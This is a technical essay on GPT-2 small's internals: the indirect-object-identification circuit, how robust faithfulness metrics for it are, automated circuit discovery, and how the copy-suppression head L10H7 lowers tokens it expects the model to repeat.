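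It is easy to see how a duplicate-token head could write a relative position. In GPT-2's first layer, the residual stream at each position is just the token's embedding E plus a position vector p. A head that matches tokens with themselves also matches the current token with itself, so at the second "John" it splits its attention. Say it puts weight w on the first "John" and the rest on the second. With M as its OV matrix, and leaving out LayerNorm, the head writes

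M(E(John) + w · p_S1 + (1 − w) · p_S2) = M(E(John) + p_S2) + w · M(p_S1 − p_S2)

If "John" were new, the head would write only M(E(John) + p_S2). The remaining term appears only when "John" has appeared earlier, and depends on the difference between the two position vectors. The output of one head can therefore show both that a token is a repeat and roughly how far back the earlier copy is.

The first-layer heads appear to cover different distances. L0H1 attends mostly to nearby repeats, with attention falling off roughly exponentially with distance. L0H10 also has a short range. L0H5, which is not in the IOI circuit, spreads its attention more evenly over near and distant copies. Kissane and colleagues independently labelled it a duplicate-token head because nine of the ten autoencoder features they most associated with it involved repeated tokens. In the example prompt, the two "Johns"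 are six tokens apart, which is close enough for L0H1 and L0H10. L0H5 would be more useful for a term that recurs once a paragraph.

*How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* proposes a way for an MLP layer to turn the difference between position vectors into a usable distance. Suppose the position vectors lie along a smooth curve. Over a short stretch the curve is nearly straight, so the difference between two vectors is roughly their distance times the local direction. That direction changes along the curve, so the toy network has a series of reference points, each with a pair of neurons that respond only nearby. Both neurons in a pair receive the same large input, but the small part that depends on distance has opposite signs in the two. Subtracting one neuron's output from the other's cancels what they share, including any noise, and leaves the distance. The post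 suggests that GPT-2 does something like this, but it works out the mechanism in a toy model and doesn't demonstrate it in GPT-2.

### Communication channels in the weights

The S-inhibition heads still have to pick this information out of a stream with 768 dimensions. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick looked for the directions they use by examining the weights. They started from a composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced, which measures how far one head writes into the directions that another reads:

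CS(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖)

W₁ and W₂ are the relevant matrices of the two heads, and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. When computed on whole matrices, the score was too noisy to reliably rank heads known to interact above random pairs.

Splitting each matrix by singular value decomposition made the scores much clearer. The decomposition rewrites a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 parts, each of which reads from one direction and writes to another. Two of L3H0's parts scored far higher with the S-inhibition head L7H9 than the other 62 did. On long sequences of random tokens with repeats inserted, those two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well. The duplicate-token signal from L3H0 therefore travels in about two dimensions.

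The next link, from the S-inhibition heads to the name mover L9H9, is concentrated in even fewer parts. In L8H6, a single part dominated, composing with L9H9 five standard deviations more strongly than the average part. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts.

Merullo and colleagues edited the weights to test whether the model uses these channels. They measured L9H9's attention to the indirect object minus its attention to the first mention of the subject. Deleting the strongest-composing part of one S-inhibition head usually lowered this difference by 7 to 14%, although the deletion had little effect in L7H3. When they kept only the strongest-composing part of each S-inhibition head, the average difference fell from 0.7 to 0.3, so four parts out of 256 preserved a little under half of the effect. Keeping the part with the largest singular value in each head instead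 left only 0.04.

Replacing L8H10's output with a scaled vector along its channel also changed which name the name mover avoided. Scaling the vector one way made the name mover avoid the first name, and scaling it the other way made it avoid the second, on prompts with either order of names. The replacement contained nothing that L8H10 had read from the prompt, so the channel must carry something like "avoid name one" or "avoid name two", with no information about who the people are. Adding vectors from L3H0's two-dimensional channel at either name also changed which one the name mover avoided. Intervening on random heads or on other parts of the same heads did not have these effects.

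Interventions of this kind can mislead because a patch can push the model along a path it doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues compared theirs with published benchmarks for this problem. Swapping the S-inhibition channel between two nearly identical prompts removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average, compared with −8% for a baseline. The swap changed the answer to the other name in 35% of cases, compared with 0% for the baseline and 45.1% for a direction optimized for the task. The channel is evidently a major part of the mechanism, but swapping it usually brings the two names close to a tie without reversing the choice.

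We can learn less about the induction route from the weights. When the researchers scored the connection from the previous-token head L4H11 to the induction head L5H5, no part stood out. But in a different model, Pythia-160m, they found an induction head that composed strongly with the main part of an S-inhibition head, which suggests the two types of head can be connected in the same way elsewhere.

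### Before or after "and"

If L8H10 only conveys which of two names to avoid, the exact distance between the mentions may not matter by the time the signal reaches the name movers. Kissane and colleagues found that the induction layers also depend little on this distance. They found that these layers depend instead on whether the repeated name's first mention came before or after the "and" in "Mary and John".

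They first used their sparse autoencoder for layer 5, which contains L5H5, to break the layer's attention output at the second "John" into features, then removed these one at a time. Hundreds of features were active at this position on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three were active on repeated tokens. Two mattered most in prompts where the subject came first and seemed to mark a token that had earlier appeared before "and". The third mattered when the indirect object came first and seemed to mark a token that had appeared after "and". The same three features stood out when the researchers patched only the value inputs to the S-inhibition heads.

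People assign labels like these by looking at examples, and the labels can be wrong. Kissane and colleagues describe a similar feature in layer 3 as marking a token that was previously followed by "and" or "or". In their examples, such as "and Flores" and "and Tom", the token comes after the conjunction. The examples support a link with "and", but they suggest the label has the order reversed.

The better evidence comes from an experiment that doesn't use the autoencoder. Kissane and colleagues replaced the whole attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with the output from an altered prompt. They reported the result on a scale where 0% is the logit difference with that output set to zero and 100% is the normal logit difference.

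- In one version they changed all the names, put filler text at the start, and added more filler between the two mentions of the subject. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". This kept 93% of the logit difference.
- In another they changed only "and" to "alongside". This kept just 43%.

The 93% figure is hard to reconcile with the view that these layers mainly send the distance between the two mentions, because the filler changed that distance. The "alongside" result also counts against a general marker for "second name in the sentence", because the order of the names stayed the same.

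The word "and" seems to be only part of the signal. When it was replaced, 29% of the effect remained with "including", 35% with a comma, 47% with "with" and 68% with "plus". "Plus" may preserve the most because the model treats it as a kind of "and". There may also be a weaker signal for the order of the names that doesn't need a conjunction.

The experiment also left the earlier duplicate-token heads unchanged, so L0H1, L0H10 and L3H0 were still responding to the original prompt, with its original distances. They could be sending a relative position to the S-inhibition heads while the induction layers send information about "and". The layer-3 feature complicates this division of labor, because it suggests that at least one duplicate-token head may also be sensitive to "and".

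The earlier experiments don't help answer this question. All 15 of Wang and colleagues' templates join the first two names with "and", so whenever the researchers inverted the position signal, they also moved the repeated name to the other side of "and".

The S-inhibition heads also seem to use the signal differently depending on the order of the names. Kissane and colleagues traced it from layer 5 through L8H6 to the name mover L9H9. When the indirect object came first, as in "Mary and John … John", the signal lowered the attention score of the name after "and", which is the subject. In "John and Mary … John", it raised the score of the name after "and", which is the indirect object. So when the subject comes first, an S-inhibition head works partly by promoting the right name. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in the attention scores over 100 prompts.

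### How does an induction head write a position?

None of this explains how L5H5's OV circuit produces the signal.

Ordinary copying might be enough for half of the prompts. In "John and Mary went to the store, John gave", the word after the first "John" is "and". If L5H5 attends to that "and" and copies it to the second "John", as it does on random tokens, the S-inhibition heads could use the copied word as a marker that the name first appeared before "and". This is an inference from the word order, but it fits the two features that matter most on these prompts.

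It doesn't work for "Mary and John went to the store, John gave". The induction head attends to "went" there, and that word doesn't show that "John" came after "and". The information would already have to be in the residual stream at "went", perhaps because earlier heads had copied it forward from "John". Or another head in layer 5 could supply it, since the autoencoder covers the whole layer and not just L5H5.

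One could test this directly by passing the residual stream at S1+1 through L5H5's OV matrix and measuring how strongly each "and" feature appears in the output, separately for the two name orders. If copying is the mechanism, the embedding of "and" should produce most of the signal when the subject comes first. When the indirect object comes first, removing each earlier head's contribution at "went" in turn should show which heads brought the information there.

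## Does the explanation hold under changed prompts and stricter tests?

Wang and colleagues propose that the circuit works by dropping repeated names. This is easy to test with a prompt that repeats "Mary" as well as the other name, because the procedure would then drop both and have no answer.

They tested this by adding a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the sentence in which John gives something away. As a control, they replaced "Mary" with "John" in the added sentence.

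| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the indirect object | Prompts where the subject scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Subject repeated once more | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Indirect object repeated | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence alone does not confuse the model. Repeating "Mary" does make the model perform worse, as the procedure implies. But the model still prefers the right name in more than three quarters of the prompts, so it must have some way of telling two repeated names apart, which Wang and colleagues did not identify. They noticed that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", which cannot happen on the original prompts. They also concede that someone could have found these prompts without knowing about the circuit.

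### The isolated circuit does better than the model

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both the full model and the isolated circuit on such prompts. Their DoubleIO prompts mention the indirect object twice, by adding a remark such as "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. TripleIO prompts add a third mention, such as "Mary sat on a bench." The team generated 200 prompts of each kind.

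| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The original circuit does as well on TripleIO prompts as on ordinary prompts, even though "Mary" is the most repeated name in them and a circuit that dropped repeated names should fail. Its logit difference is about 2.6 times the full model's.

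The way researchers isolate a circuit explains this. They keep each head's output only at certain token positions and replace all other outputs with averages, a method called mean ablation. The duplicate-token and induction heads are kept at the second "John" but not at the second "Mary", so ablation removes the information that "Mary" is repeated before it can reach the S-inhibition heads. In effect, the experimenters' choice of positions determines which repeated name the circuit avoids. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking" and describe it as a by-product of the ablation, not something the full model does.

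They traced the effect by comparing how strongly each head responds to the two repeats. In the full model, L8H6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". The induction heads L5H5 and L5H9 also change. In the full model, they respond about equally to both repeats, as expected of heads whose matching rule applies to any repeated token. L6H9 favors "John" even in the full model, while L5H8 leans towards "Mary". The most important induction head, L5H5, therefore marks both names as repeats, and the choice between them has to come from other heads.

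To get closer to the full model, Nainani and colleagues restored the connections that carry information from the extra mentions of "Mary", 10 for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO. This brought the circuits to 77% and 79% of the model's logit difference. Both new circuits contain all 26 original heads. The original 110 connections make up 92% of the DoubleIO circuit and 85% of the TripleIO circuit.

These overlaps partly reflect the method, since the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it. Path patching on the new prompts is better evidence of reuse. It identified the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no other head had a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover. The heads that help when carrying information from the second "John" had the opposite effect when carrying it from the second "Mary". GPT-2 seems to use the same heads for both names,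 and the two signals compete.

### How does the model choose between two repeated names?

Some S-inhibition heads favor the right repeat even in the full model, without the knockout. L7H3 and L7H9 attend mostly to the second "John", and L8H10 also favors it. This could explain why the model usually succeeds, but it doesn't explain why these heads attend where they do.

In all these prompts, the second "John" is both the subject of the last clause and the most recent name. A rule of avoiding the last clause's subject, or of avoiding the most recent name, would give the right answer every time, including on the original prompts. Neither rule can fully explain the model's behavior, because repeating "Mary" lowers the logit difference. The model may detect every repeat but give more weight to some than to others.

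Both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when the indirect object comes first. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the previous-token head L2H2 helps determine which name the model predicts, because it attends much more to whichever name comes first.

The direction of this effect is puzzling. A stronger signal from L2H2 should help the induction heads detect the first name as a repeat. When "Mary" comes first, that should make the model less likely to predict "Mary", yet the model does better in this order. The templates also always put "and" after the first name, so L2H2 could be responding to that word rather than to the order of the names. Nainani and colleagues leave a more detailed study to future work.

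An informal experiment, posted online without peer review, put a second "Mary" inside a place name, as in "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to". The control prompts used a neutral name such as "Cedar Park". Over 128 matched pairs, the logit difference fell by only 0.23 on average, though the change varied widely between pairs (standard deviation 0.84). The share of prompts in which the correct name had the higher logit fell from 95.4% to 94.5%.

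The duplicate-token heads still detected the repeat. From the "Mary" in "Mary Park", they put slightly more than half of their attention on the earlier "Mary", compared with almost none in the control. But the S-inhibition heads mostly kept attending to the second "John". Detecting a repeated name is apparently not enough to suppress it. Grammar may make the difference, since "Mary" is the subject of a clause in "Mary was happy" but not in "Mary Park". The experiment did not include patching, so it cannot show which heads caused the result.

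### How much of the mechanism is in the circuit?

Wang and colleagues used repeated names to test the algorithm. They also ran tests to check whether they had found the right heads. The first, faithfulness, measures how close the circuit's performance is to the full model's. The circuit achieves 87% of the model's logit difference.

A faithful circuit can still omit much of the mechanism. If a model contains two identical sub-circuits, either of which can do the task, a researcher who finds only one would still get a perfect faithfulness score. GPT-2 has similar redundancy. Removing all three name mover heads lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads take over.

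The second test, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. It requires the circuit and the model to behave alike even after the same heads are missing from both. For a set K of heads in circuit C, with M as the full model and F as the average logit difference:

incompleteness(K) = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This should be small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to check. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps. They then used a greedy search, which starts with an empty set and repeatedly draws ten random candidates, adding the one that widens the gap most. It found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. They list four of the sets, without giving the gap for each:

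| Induction heads | Previous-token heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5, L5H8 | L2H2 | L9H6, L9H9 |
| L5H8 | L4H11 | L8H6, L9H9, L10H7, L11H10 |
| L5H5 | L2H2, L4H11 | L10H7 |
| L5H8 | L2H2 | L3H0, L9H9, L10H7, L11H2, L11H10 |

All four sets contain an induction head and a previous-token head. Four random sets of the same sizes would all include one of the two previous-token heads only about 2% of the time. Four sets is a small sample, and the search may have reached some of them by similar routes. Still, the pattern suggests that the circuit is least complete around the induction branch. Heads outside the circuit could perhaps do part of that branch's work, or may depend on it in ways the circuit leaves out. The published gaps are absolute values, so they do not show whether the model performed better or worse than the circuit.

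Faithfulness is a weak test by itself. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit from just 13 heads, leaving out the negative heads, the backup heads and the fuzzier induction and duplicate-token heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, it was less complete than the full circuit, but when they used the greedy search to choose which heads to remove, both circuits had similarly large gaps from the model.

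### Different ablations, different scores

The 87% also depends on choices that look like technical details. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the measurement while varying these choices:

- Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of specific connections between heads, but they tested it by keeping or ablating whole heads. Ablating individual connections gave much higher scores. With the circuit's token positions respected, the median was well above 100%.
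- Replacing activations with those from a single three-name prompt, instead of an average over many, gave lower scores. The difference was statistically significant for whole heads but not for individual connections.
- Ablating at every token position, without the circuit's distinctions between positions, also lowered the scores.
- Scores rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and were higher for prompts with the subject first.

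A score above 100% means the circuit gives the right name a larger advantage than the full model does, so the omitted parts must, on balance, reduce that advantage. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because ablating connections at specific positions most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first and then divided:

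faithfulness = average(circuit) / average(model)

Calculating the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. The ratios vary widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to about 50 percentage points and a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A ratio can become this large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

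Some of these choices have no correct option, because the ablation helps define the task. Averages over three-name prompts preserve what those prompts have in common, including the signal that a name comes next. The 87% therefore measures the choice between two names, given that the model will produce a name. Miller and colleagues recommend zero ablation for anyone who also wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name. They argue that Wang and colleagues might have found a different circuit and algorithm with a different method.

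### Do other methods find the same heads?

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which connections to follow. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) automated this step in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output and replaces each connection's signal with the signal from a different prompt. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. It measures this change with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens and is zero when the two distributions are identical.

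In one run on IOI, ACDC kept nine heads, all of which belong to the circuit of 26. That is good precision, but the run used 50 prompts from a single template and missed most of the circuit, including both negative heads. The paper inconsistently lists the previous-token heads both among the classes found and among those missing.

At a much lower threshold, ACDC recovered the previous-token and negative heads, but it also kept many heads outside the circuit, such as L9H2 and L11H11. When Conmy and colleagues had it maximize the logit difference instead of matching the model's predictions, it found no negative heads at any threshold. This is unsurprising, because removing negative heads raises the logit difference.

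Other methods do better on these classes. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports finding both negative heads and L2H2, and presents this as an advantage over ACDC. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) recovers all three name movers, both negative heads and three backup heads in its first step. In earlier layers, it finds L4H11, as well as heads that Wang and colleagues did not describe, and L2H2 is a top contender. The replication is not fully independent, because the search used Wang and colleagues' analysis to choose which token positions to examine.

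The same search ranks the duplicate-token head L3H0 as highly relevant to the induction heads at the second "John". Nainani and colleagues also think that L3H0's behavior affects L5H5 and L5H9. But Wang and colleagues had found no significant effect through the induction heads' queries, the most natural route for such a connection. The methods measure different things, so both results could be right if L3H0 influences the induction heads in a way that hardly changes the final choice of name.

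These searches support the claim that the listed heads matter. They support the algorithm much less, because they measure how much a component contributes, not what it computes. The tests with repeated names examine the algorithm more directly. In those tests, the same heads stay important, but the rule "drop any repeated name" fails.

A 2026 test addresses something in between, namely whether heads in the same class really do the same job. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, swapped the weights of two heads and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the heads have the same function, the swap should change little. They swapped the QK and OV circuits separately and averaged the two effects:

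distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is a symmetric measure of how much the predictions before and after the swap differ. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1, with high scores when heads are closer to their own class than to any other. The published grouping of 18 IOI circuit heads into six classes scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groupings. The classes evidently reflect real similarities, but they still overlap a lot.

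Haklay and colleagues developed this test because agreement with published results was a poor check on automated research. They had built an agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 to run experiments and describe what each head does. Its descriptions often matched published ones, but the model could also list the IOI circuit's heads and their roles from memory when asked directly. Heavily scrambling the experimental results made the agent's descriptions worse, so it was not relying on memory alone. Even so, a language model's agreement with Wang and colleagues on this circuit is weak evidence that their account is right.

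Published labels for attention heads can also be wrong or incomplete. Earlier researchers had labelled L2H6 in Pythia-160m, another small model, as a previous-token head in its IOI circuit. Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 samples of ordinary text and found that it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

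## How does a negative head suppress a copied token?

Two heads in GPT-2 small, L10H7 and L11H10, reduce the model's preference for the right answer on the indirect-object prompts. They attend to names, as the name movers do, but lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues found these negative heads but did not explain why a model would have them. In *Copy Suppression*, first released in 2023, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024) studied L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that one pattern, which they named copy suppression, accounts for most of what it does. If earlier layers already predict a token, and that token occurs in the context, the head attends to it and lowers its logit.

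### "All's fair in love and …"

Their main example is the phrase "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war". The mechanism has three steps:

1. **Copying.** Components in earlier layers raise the logit of "love", a word already in the context.
2. **Attention.** At "and", L10H7 forms its query from a residual stream that now contains the prediction "love". The query matches the key at the earlier "love", so the head attends there.
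3. **Suppression.** The OV circuit writes a vector that points away from the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers that token's logit.

McDougall, Conmy and Rushing report in *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a post about the paper, that ablating L10H7 makes the model complete the phrase as "love and love".

L10H7 doesn't need to know anything about the proverb. It lowers "love", and "war" gains because the probabilities have to sum to one. Here is the effect with invented logits, pretending that only three tokens are possible and that the head lowers "love" by 2:

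| Next token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| love | 3 | 57% | 1 | 15% |
| war | 2.5 | 35% | 2.5 | 69% |
| peace | 1 | 8% | 1 | 15% |

"War" stays about 4.5 times as likely as "peace" throughout, so the preference for "war" must come from other components. The head helps only if the copied token is wrong. If the correct next token were "love", the same output would cut its probability from 57% to 15%.

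The copying in this example isn't induction, because "and" occurs only once and an induction head has no earlier occurrence to match. But L10H7 responds to the prediction regardless of which component made it. After "lamp seven river lamp", induction heads make "seven" more likely, and L10H7 should then suppress it, a behavior known as anti-induction.

Three types of head in GPT-2 small look for a match between tokens, but they compare different things:

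| Head | What the query represents | What the key represents | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | Current token | Token at the attended position | Signals a repeat to later heads |
| Induction | Current token | Token before the attended position | Raises the logit of the attended token |
| Copy suppression | Predicted next token | Token at the attended position | Lowers the logit of the attended token |

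The IOI prompts fit the same description. The name movers L9H6 and L9H9 write "Mary" into the residual stream at the last position. One layer later, L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit, but not enough to change the answer. L10H7's attention to "Mary" depends on the name movers, so the head does not always attend to the indirect object.

To test this dependence, McDougall and colleagues replaced the negative heads' input from the name movers with activations from prompts containing three different names. L10H7 and L11H10 then attended almost equally to the indirect object and the first mention of the subject, with attention weights that differed by 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. So removing the name movers gives the negative heads less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the compensation by later heads in that experiment.

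A head can respond to a copied token only if an earlier layer has copied it. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes heads in small list-sorting models that resemble copy-suppression heads in what they attend to. But these heads work in parallel with the copying heads and cannot receive their output, so they cannot correct a prediction the way L10H7 does.

### How often does this happen in ordinary text?

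McDougall and colleagues searched OpenWebText, an open reproduction of GPT-2's training data, for places where ablating L10H7 increased the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token). They sampled from the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect, which accounted for half of its total benefit.

They counted a prediction as copy suppression if it met three conditions, one for each step:

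- Before L10H7, the logit lens showed a token from the context among the model's ten most likely next tokens.
- That token was one of the two in the context to which L10H7 attended most.
- It was also one of the ten tokens whose logits L10H7 lowered most.

Of the sampled predictions, 80% met all three conditions. In one example, the text said that Adobe users had picked "easy-to-guess Adobe passwords". After "Adobe", the model was likely to predict "Adobe" again, and L10H7 lowered that prediction in favor of "passwords". In another example, from a passage about stopping "cocaine and alcohol", the head lowered the prediction of a second "cocaine".

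The first condition is easy to meet, because common words such as "the" are often both in the context and likely to come next. The last is much stricter, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The main limitation is that the sample covers only cases where the head helped a lot. It provides little evidence about the other 95% of predictions, or about those that the head made worse.

The team also checked whether L10H7 acts on the logits directly or by changing what later components do. Ablating its direct path to the output raised the average loss by 0.0102, from about 3.03, while ablating the indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Up to half of the indirect effect went through L11H10, which also suppresses copied tokens, but does so less when L10H7 has already suppressed them. Both changes in average loss are small, but the larger direct effect justifies concentrating on what the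 head writes to the output.

### Which tokens does the head lower?

The weights offer a way to test the last step on every token in the vocabulary, without choosing any text. Suppose L10H7 attends to a single position, which contains information about only one token. Its effect on the logits is then given by a column of this matrix:

W_U W_OV MLP0(W_E)

W_U is the unembedding, W_OV is the head's OV matrix (W_O W_V), and MLP0(W_E) is the output of the first MLP layer for each token's embedding. McDougall and colleagues use this output in place of the raw embedding because later layers seem to use it to identify tokens. When they deleted the raw embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP layer, the average loss fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

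The matrix has a row and a column for every token. The column for "love" lists how much the head adds to each token's logit when it attends to "love", ignoring the scaling by LayerNorm. The diagonal entry in that column is the effect on "love" itself. In a head that copies, the diagonal entries should be large and positive. A strongly negative diagonal means the head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to.

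For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column, compared with about 0.02% expected by chance. For 98.86% of tokens, it is in the lowest 5%. Many of the exceptions are function words, such as "of", "the" and "to".

Real text gives similar results. The researchers measured L10H7's direct effect on the logits whenever the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

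However, L10H7 often lowered another token more than the one it attended to. In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten it lowered most, but not the first. In 90% of those cases, the token lowered most was closely related to the attended one, such as a plural, a capitalized form or a word with the same root. For example, after "America's private prisons … the biggest private", the head attends to "prisons" and lowers "prison" most. Related words have similar vectors, which explains some of this, but McDougall and colleagues think similarity alone doesn't fully explain it. They suggest that L10H7 suppresses a word along with its variants.

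### Does its attention follow the prediction?

The corresponding matrix for attention is

W_U W_QK MLP0(W_E)

where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices (W_Qᵀ W_K). Each row represents a query that contains nothing but the unembedding vector of one predicted token. Each column represents a key for one token in the context. The row for "love" therefore shows how strongly the head would attend to every possible token if the model were predicting "love". If L10H7 looks for the predicted token, the largest entry in each row should be on the diagonal. This is the case in 95.72% of rows.

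A head might also score high on this test because it matches the current token with earlier copies of itself, as duplicate-token heads do. This simpler explanation has to be ruled out because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and its unembedding, so the vector for predicting "love" is also the vector for having just read "love".

As a control, McDougall and colleagues replaced W_U with MLP0(W_E) on the query side, so that the query represented the current token in the form that later layers use. They then ranked the entries in each row and recorded the rank of the diagonal entry. For L10H7, the median rank was 1 when the query was the predicted token and between 64 and 79, depending on the exact form of the embedding, when it was the current token. The duplicate-token head L3H0 showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of about 1,900 for the predicted token and 2 for the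 current one.

L10H7 still ranks the current token far above chance, so the two kinds of match are not completely separate. But the reversal between the heads is good evidence that L10H7 is specialized for predictions. The name movers did much worse on every version of the test, with a best median rank of 561.

In the 2023 version of the paper, McDougall and colleagues also applied the test to every head in a larger model, GPT-2 Medium. The two that stood out were negative heads, among the three that most lowered the right answer on IOI prompts. But they found no head as clean as L10H7 in larger models. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) identified heads in three Pythia models that attend to the repeated name in IOI prompts and lower its logit. These heads make the right answer more likely, whereas L10H7 makes it less likely. Their attention and output fit the last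 two steps of copy suppression, but those measurements don't establish that the attention depends on an earlier prediction.

### Removing everything except copy suppression

The two matrices describe what the head would do with idealized inputs. To estimate how much of L10H7's actual behavior is copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues designed an ablation that deletes everything else the head does. If the model's predictions hardly change, the deleted behavior had little effect on them.

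At position D, the head sums the vectors r(D, S) = A(D, S) · W_O W_V x_S over all positions S it attends to. The ablation restricts these vectors in two ways.

The OV part restricts what the head can write. It keeps only the component of r(D, S) along the unembedding vector of the token at S, and only if that component is negative. With u_S as that unembedding vector scaled to length 1, what remains is

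min(0, r(D, S) · u_S) · u_S

So from the position of "love", the head can lower "love", but it can't raise it or write in any direction unrelated to it.

The QK part restricts where the head can read from. At each position D, the researchers use the logit lens to measure how strongly the model predicts each context token. They keep the vectors from the 5% of context tokens with the highest predicted probability and replace the rest with their averages. At "and" in the proverb, they keep the vector from "love".

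They then compared the model's predictions with and without the ablation, using KL divergence averaged over OpenWebText. As a baseline, they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect:

effect explained = 1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

D_CSPA is the divergence under the copy-suppression-preserving ablation, and D_MA is the divergence under mean ablation. A score of 100% means the first ablation left the predictions unchanged, and 0% means it changed them as much as removing all of the head's direct effect.

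| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| What the head writes (OV only) | 81.1% |
| Where it reads from (QK only) | 95.2% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The OV restriction loses 18.9% of the head's effect and the QK restriction loses 4.8%. Together they lose 23.1%, almost the sum of the two, so most of the loss comes from what the head writes. One reason could be that the head also suppresses variants of the attended token, an effect the ablation weakens because it keeps only that token's direction. Copy suppression explains more of the effect where the head matters more, reaching 88.1% in the 1% of predictions that mean ablation changed most.

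### How much weight can 76.9% bear?

McDougall and colleagues describe the figure as a lower bound on the share of L10H7's role that is copy suppression. That seems too strong, because the number depends on the measure. They also tried the same ratio with the loss in place of KL divergence:

| Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Average change in loss | 82% |
| Average absolute change in loss | 45% |

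Increases and decreases in loss cancel out when averaged, but their absolute values don't. The two measures differ greatly here because L10H7 makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. Frequent harm is not unique to L10H7, as almost all heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Still, the gap between the measures means that copy suppression explains the head's overall benefit better than its effect on each individual prediction.

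KL divergence is also a favorable metric for this ablation because it gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, even if the head changes their logits a lot. The QK restriction discards those tokens and keeps only the ones the model already predicts fairly strongly. If a discarded token is the correct one, the loss changes but the KL divergence barely does.

The restrictions also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, which is another reason for caution. L10H7 had the highest score, but that score should be compared with those of the other heads rather than with zero, so a score of 60%, for instance, would not have been evidence of copy suppression.

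### The query contains more than the prediction

The ablation only partly explains the second step. It restricts which positions the head can read from, but uses the attention weights from the model's normal run. The 95.2% result therefore shows that L10H7 mostly reads from tokens the model is predicting, but not how the head finds those tokens or how strongly it will attend to one in a given context.

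According to the weights, the head could find them through the unembedding direction. To see whether it relies on this, we can split the query-side input q into a part along the predicted token's unembedding vector and a part perpendicular to it. The attention score for a key-side input k is then

score = q_∥ᵀ W_QK k + q_⊥ᵀ W_QK k

The weights test covered only the first term. When McDougall and colleagues recalculated the attention in real text from that term alone, they recovered 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence. They did not change the OV circuit, so the loss came entirely from errors in the recalculated attention.

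The researchers improved the result to 61% by including the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for each token in the vocabulary. Large errors remained in 57 of 6,000 cases, and in 39 of those the head had attended most to a capitalized word. They interpret these errors as copy suppression that their method missed, especially for names, rather than as evidence that the head does something else.

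The same gap appears on the IOI prompts. As the account predicts, L10H7 attends to "Mary" more than to "John" mainly because of what the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 write. But for both name movers, the part of the output perpendicular to the unembedding vector of "Mary" contributed slightly more to this preference than the part along it. Adding more of the unembedding direction to the query increased the attention to "Mary", so that direction has a causal effect, but the head also uses other directions.

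No one knows what the perpendicular part represents. In real text, it tends to matter most in the same cases as the unembedding direction, which suggests that it accompanies a prediction rather than triggering some unrelated behavior. In their post, McDougall and colleagues call their poor understanding of the query the main limitation of the project. They had long believed that the unembedding vector was the main input, because all their experiments had supported it, and they changed their minds only after intervening on the query directly.

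## Why do models suppress what their induction heads copy?

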